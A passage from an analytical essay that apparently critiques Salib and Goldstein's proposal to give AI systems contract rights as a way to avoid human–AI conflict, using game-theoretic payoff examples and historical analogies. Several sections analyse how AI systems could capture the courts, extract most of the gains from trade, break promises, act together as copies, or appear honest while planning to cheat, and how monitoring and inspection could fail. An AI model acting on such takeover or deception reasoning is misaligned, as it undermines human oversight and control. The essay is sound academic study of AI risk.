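Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. In one randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of research on trade and conflict between states counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence supports the general idea that trade can reduce violence, but the trading partners were all human, and neither side was about to outgrow the other as quickly as AI systems might outgrow humans.

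### If one side can override the courts

The side with the final say over the courts could cancel its own contracts. Salib and Goldstein concede that neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce contracts. They argue that a side able to do so would not want to, because continued trade is worth more than anything it could seize.

Some scholars doubt that law can play this part. Realists in international relations, such as John Mearsheimer, hold that states obey international law only when they wish to, because no world sovereign enforces it. If the relationship between humans and AI systems is similar, the rights would only describe a peace that had other causes. Salib and Goldstein reply that law does influence the companies, judges and police officers who deal with AI systems. Even a judge who thinks that peace depends on protecting an AI system's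 contract is unlikely to ignore a statute to do so. Changing the statute would therefore change what many people do.

The reply is more convincing about humans overriding the courts than about AI systems doing so. A government that wanted to cancel every AI contract would need the cooperation of thousands of officials, and some might refuse. If copies of a single AI system ran the courts and the police, they might all change their behavior at once.

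The model also leaves out an option between honest trade and attack. Suppose again that a contract creates a total of 6, normally split equally, and that each side would have 1 without the trade. A party that controlled the courts could change the rules to take 4.9 and leave the other side 1.1. The other side would lose nearly all the benefit of the trade, but it would still be slightly better off trading and so would have no reason to fight. An AI system with the final say could keep the peace with humans in this way for a very long time.

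Salib and Goldstein consider a similar worry, that a human government might tax away the property of AI systems without political rights. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts without a vote, because governments want the trade they bring. This gives some protection, but one of their footnotes contains a counterexample. The Inquisition in Portugal took the property of merchants it accused of secretly being Jewish and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal because they could not recover debts from people in prison. The country lost much of its commercial class, and the king could do little to stop it.

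They also recommend granting rights early, while AI systems are still weak, because this would show that humans mean to cooperate. They think the risk is small because people would unite to withdraw the rights if AI systems did something very frightening, such as attempting a takeover. This may reassure humans, but it makes the rights less valuable to AI systems, because a system that had kept every contract could still lose its property after a different system attacked somebody.

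Even if the proposal worked perfectly, it would share wealth more than authority. Salib and Goldstein think political rights for AI systems are probably unnecessary, and they would deny AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves. Humans would still make the laws, including those on shutdown. An AI system that did well under those laws would have less reason to fight over them, much as the employee in Carlsmith's example is less likely to steal if she likes her job.

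### What would make promises credible

The two-period example suggests that humans could rely on an AI system's promise if they expected to stay strong enough to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems from increasing their own capabilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. The penalty for breaking these rules would depend on how much the breach helped the system escape control, even if it had harmed nobody yet. They also suggest deterring attacks on humans with an off switch that works only some of the time, or with equipment that would cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover.

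An AI system could have reason to accept such limits. In the example, it gets 0.6 if humans' later chance of winning stays at 0.5, but only 0.5 if humans fight today because they fear the coming shift in power. The limits would need to be in place before that shift, since the system could refuse them afterwards.

Each side would also need to check what the other was doing. Salib and Goldstein would require AI systems to record how they use computing power and to give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They would not give AI systems a general right to privacy, because they fear a system could use it to build strength in secret. But inspection lasts only as long as both sides allow it. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty under which it and the United States had agreed to inspect each other's nuclear weapons.

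But better information does not always lead to peace. Powell discusses Britain in the 1930s, which was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions to find out. As British leaders learned more, they became more willing to fight because they concluded that they could not satisfy him. If inspecting an AI system's weights showed that it would never accept human control over shutdown, humans would have a stronger reason to act at once.

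Monitoring also uses resources. Powell shows that a state may attack because deterring a rival indefinitely would take more resources than trying to remove the threat. Suppose humans can keep their later chance of winning at 0.5 only by spending 0.1 on monitoring in each period. Peace is then worth 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 to them, and fighting is worth 1.3, so they would again prefer to fight. Whether the two sides stay at peace could therefore depend on whether monitoring is reliable and uses few resources.

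Repeated dealings help only if both sides care enough about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of contracts needed, but at a high enough discount rate no number is enough. If each contract counts for a fraction r less than the last, the value of trading for ever is 3/r, which exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06 per cent. With one contract a day, the two sides could discount the future by up to about 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace. With one a month, the limit is about 0.7 per cent a year. The discount rate has to include any chance that trade will end for other reasons, for example because human work loses its value.

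The model also sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 however long it has traded, as though it lost its past earnings when it attacked. If it kept them, 1,667 past contracts would not protect its partner. Whenever either side considered attacking, future trade would have to be worth more to it than the attack.

Even when trade is worth more to each side than war, a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium in their game. The trust needed for trade depends on how much trade is worth. If long-run trade is worth 5,100 to each side, a side should choose it only if it is at least 91 per cent sure that the other will do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, 17 per cent is enough. Granting AI systems rights early could raise this confidence, because humans would be giving up profits they could otherwise have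 kept.

An AI system might also want to keep its promises. O'Keefe and colleagues, whom Salib and Goldstein cite, argue for training AI systems to be motivated to obey the law. In the two-period example, the AI system gains 0.3 by breaking its promise and offering humans 0.1 instead of 0.4, so it would keep the promise if doing so mattered more to it than that gain. Training may let AI systems bind themselves in a way that governments can't, but humans would have to know that the training had worked, and a system that intended to cheat would have a strong reason to seem honest.

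These examples treat humans as one party and AI systems as another, but there would be many parties on each side. An AI company that shuts down a system gets the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the system will retaliate. One reckless company could therefore start a conflict that most people would have made concessions to avoid. Having many parties could also help. If several governments and several AI systems with different goals were ready to act together against whoever broke an agreement, they would supply some of the outside enforcement that Acemoglu finds missing from politics. Copies of a single AI system could not protect humans in this way, because a breach that benefited one would benefit them all.
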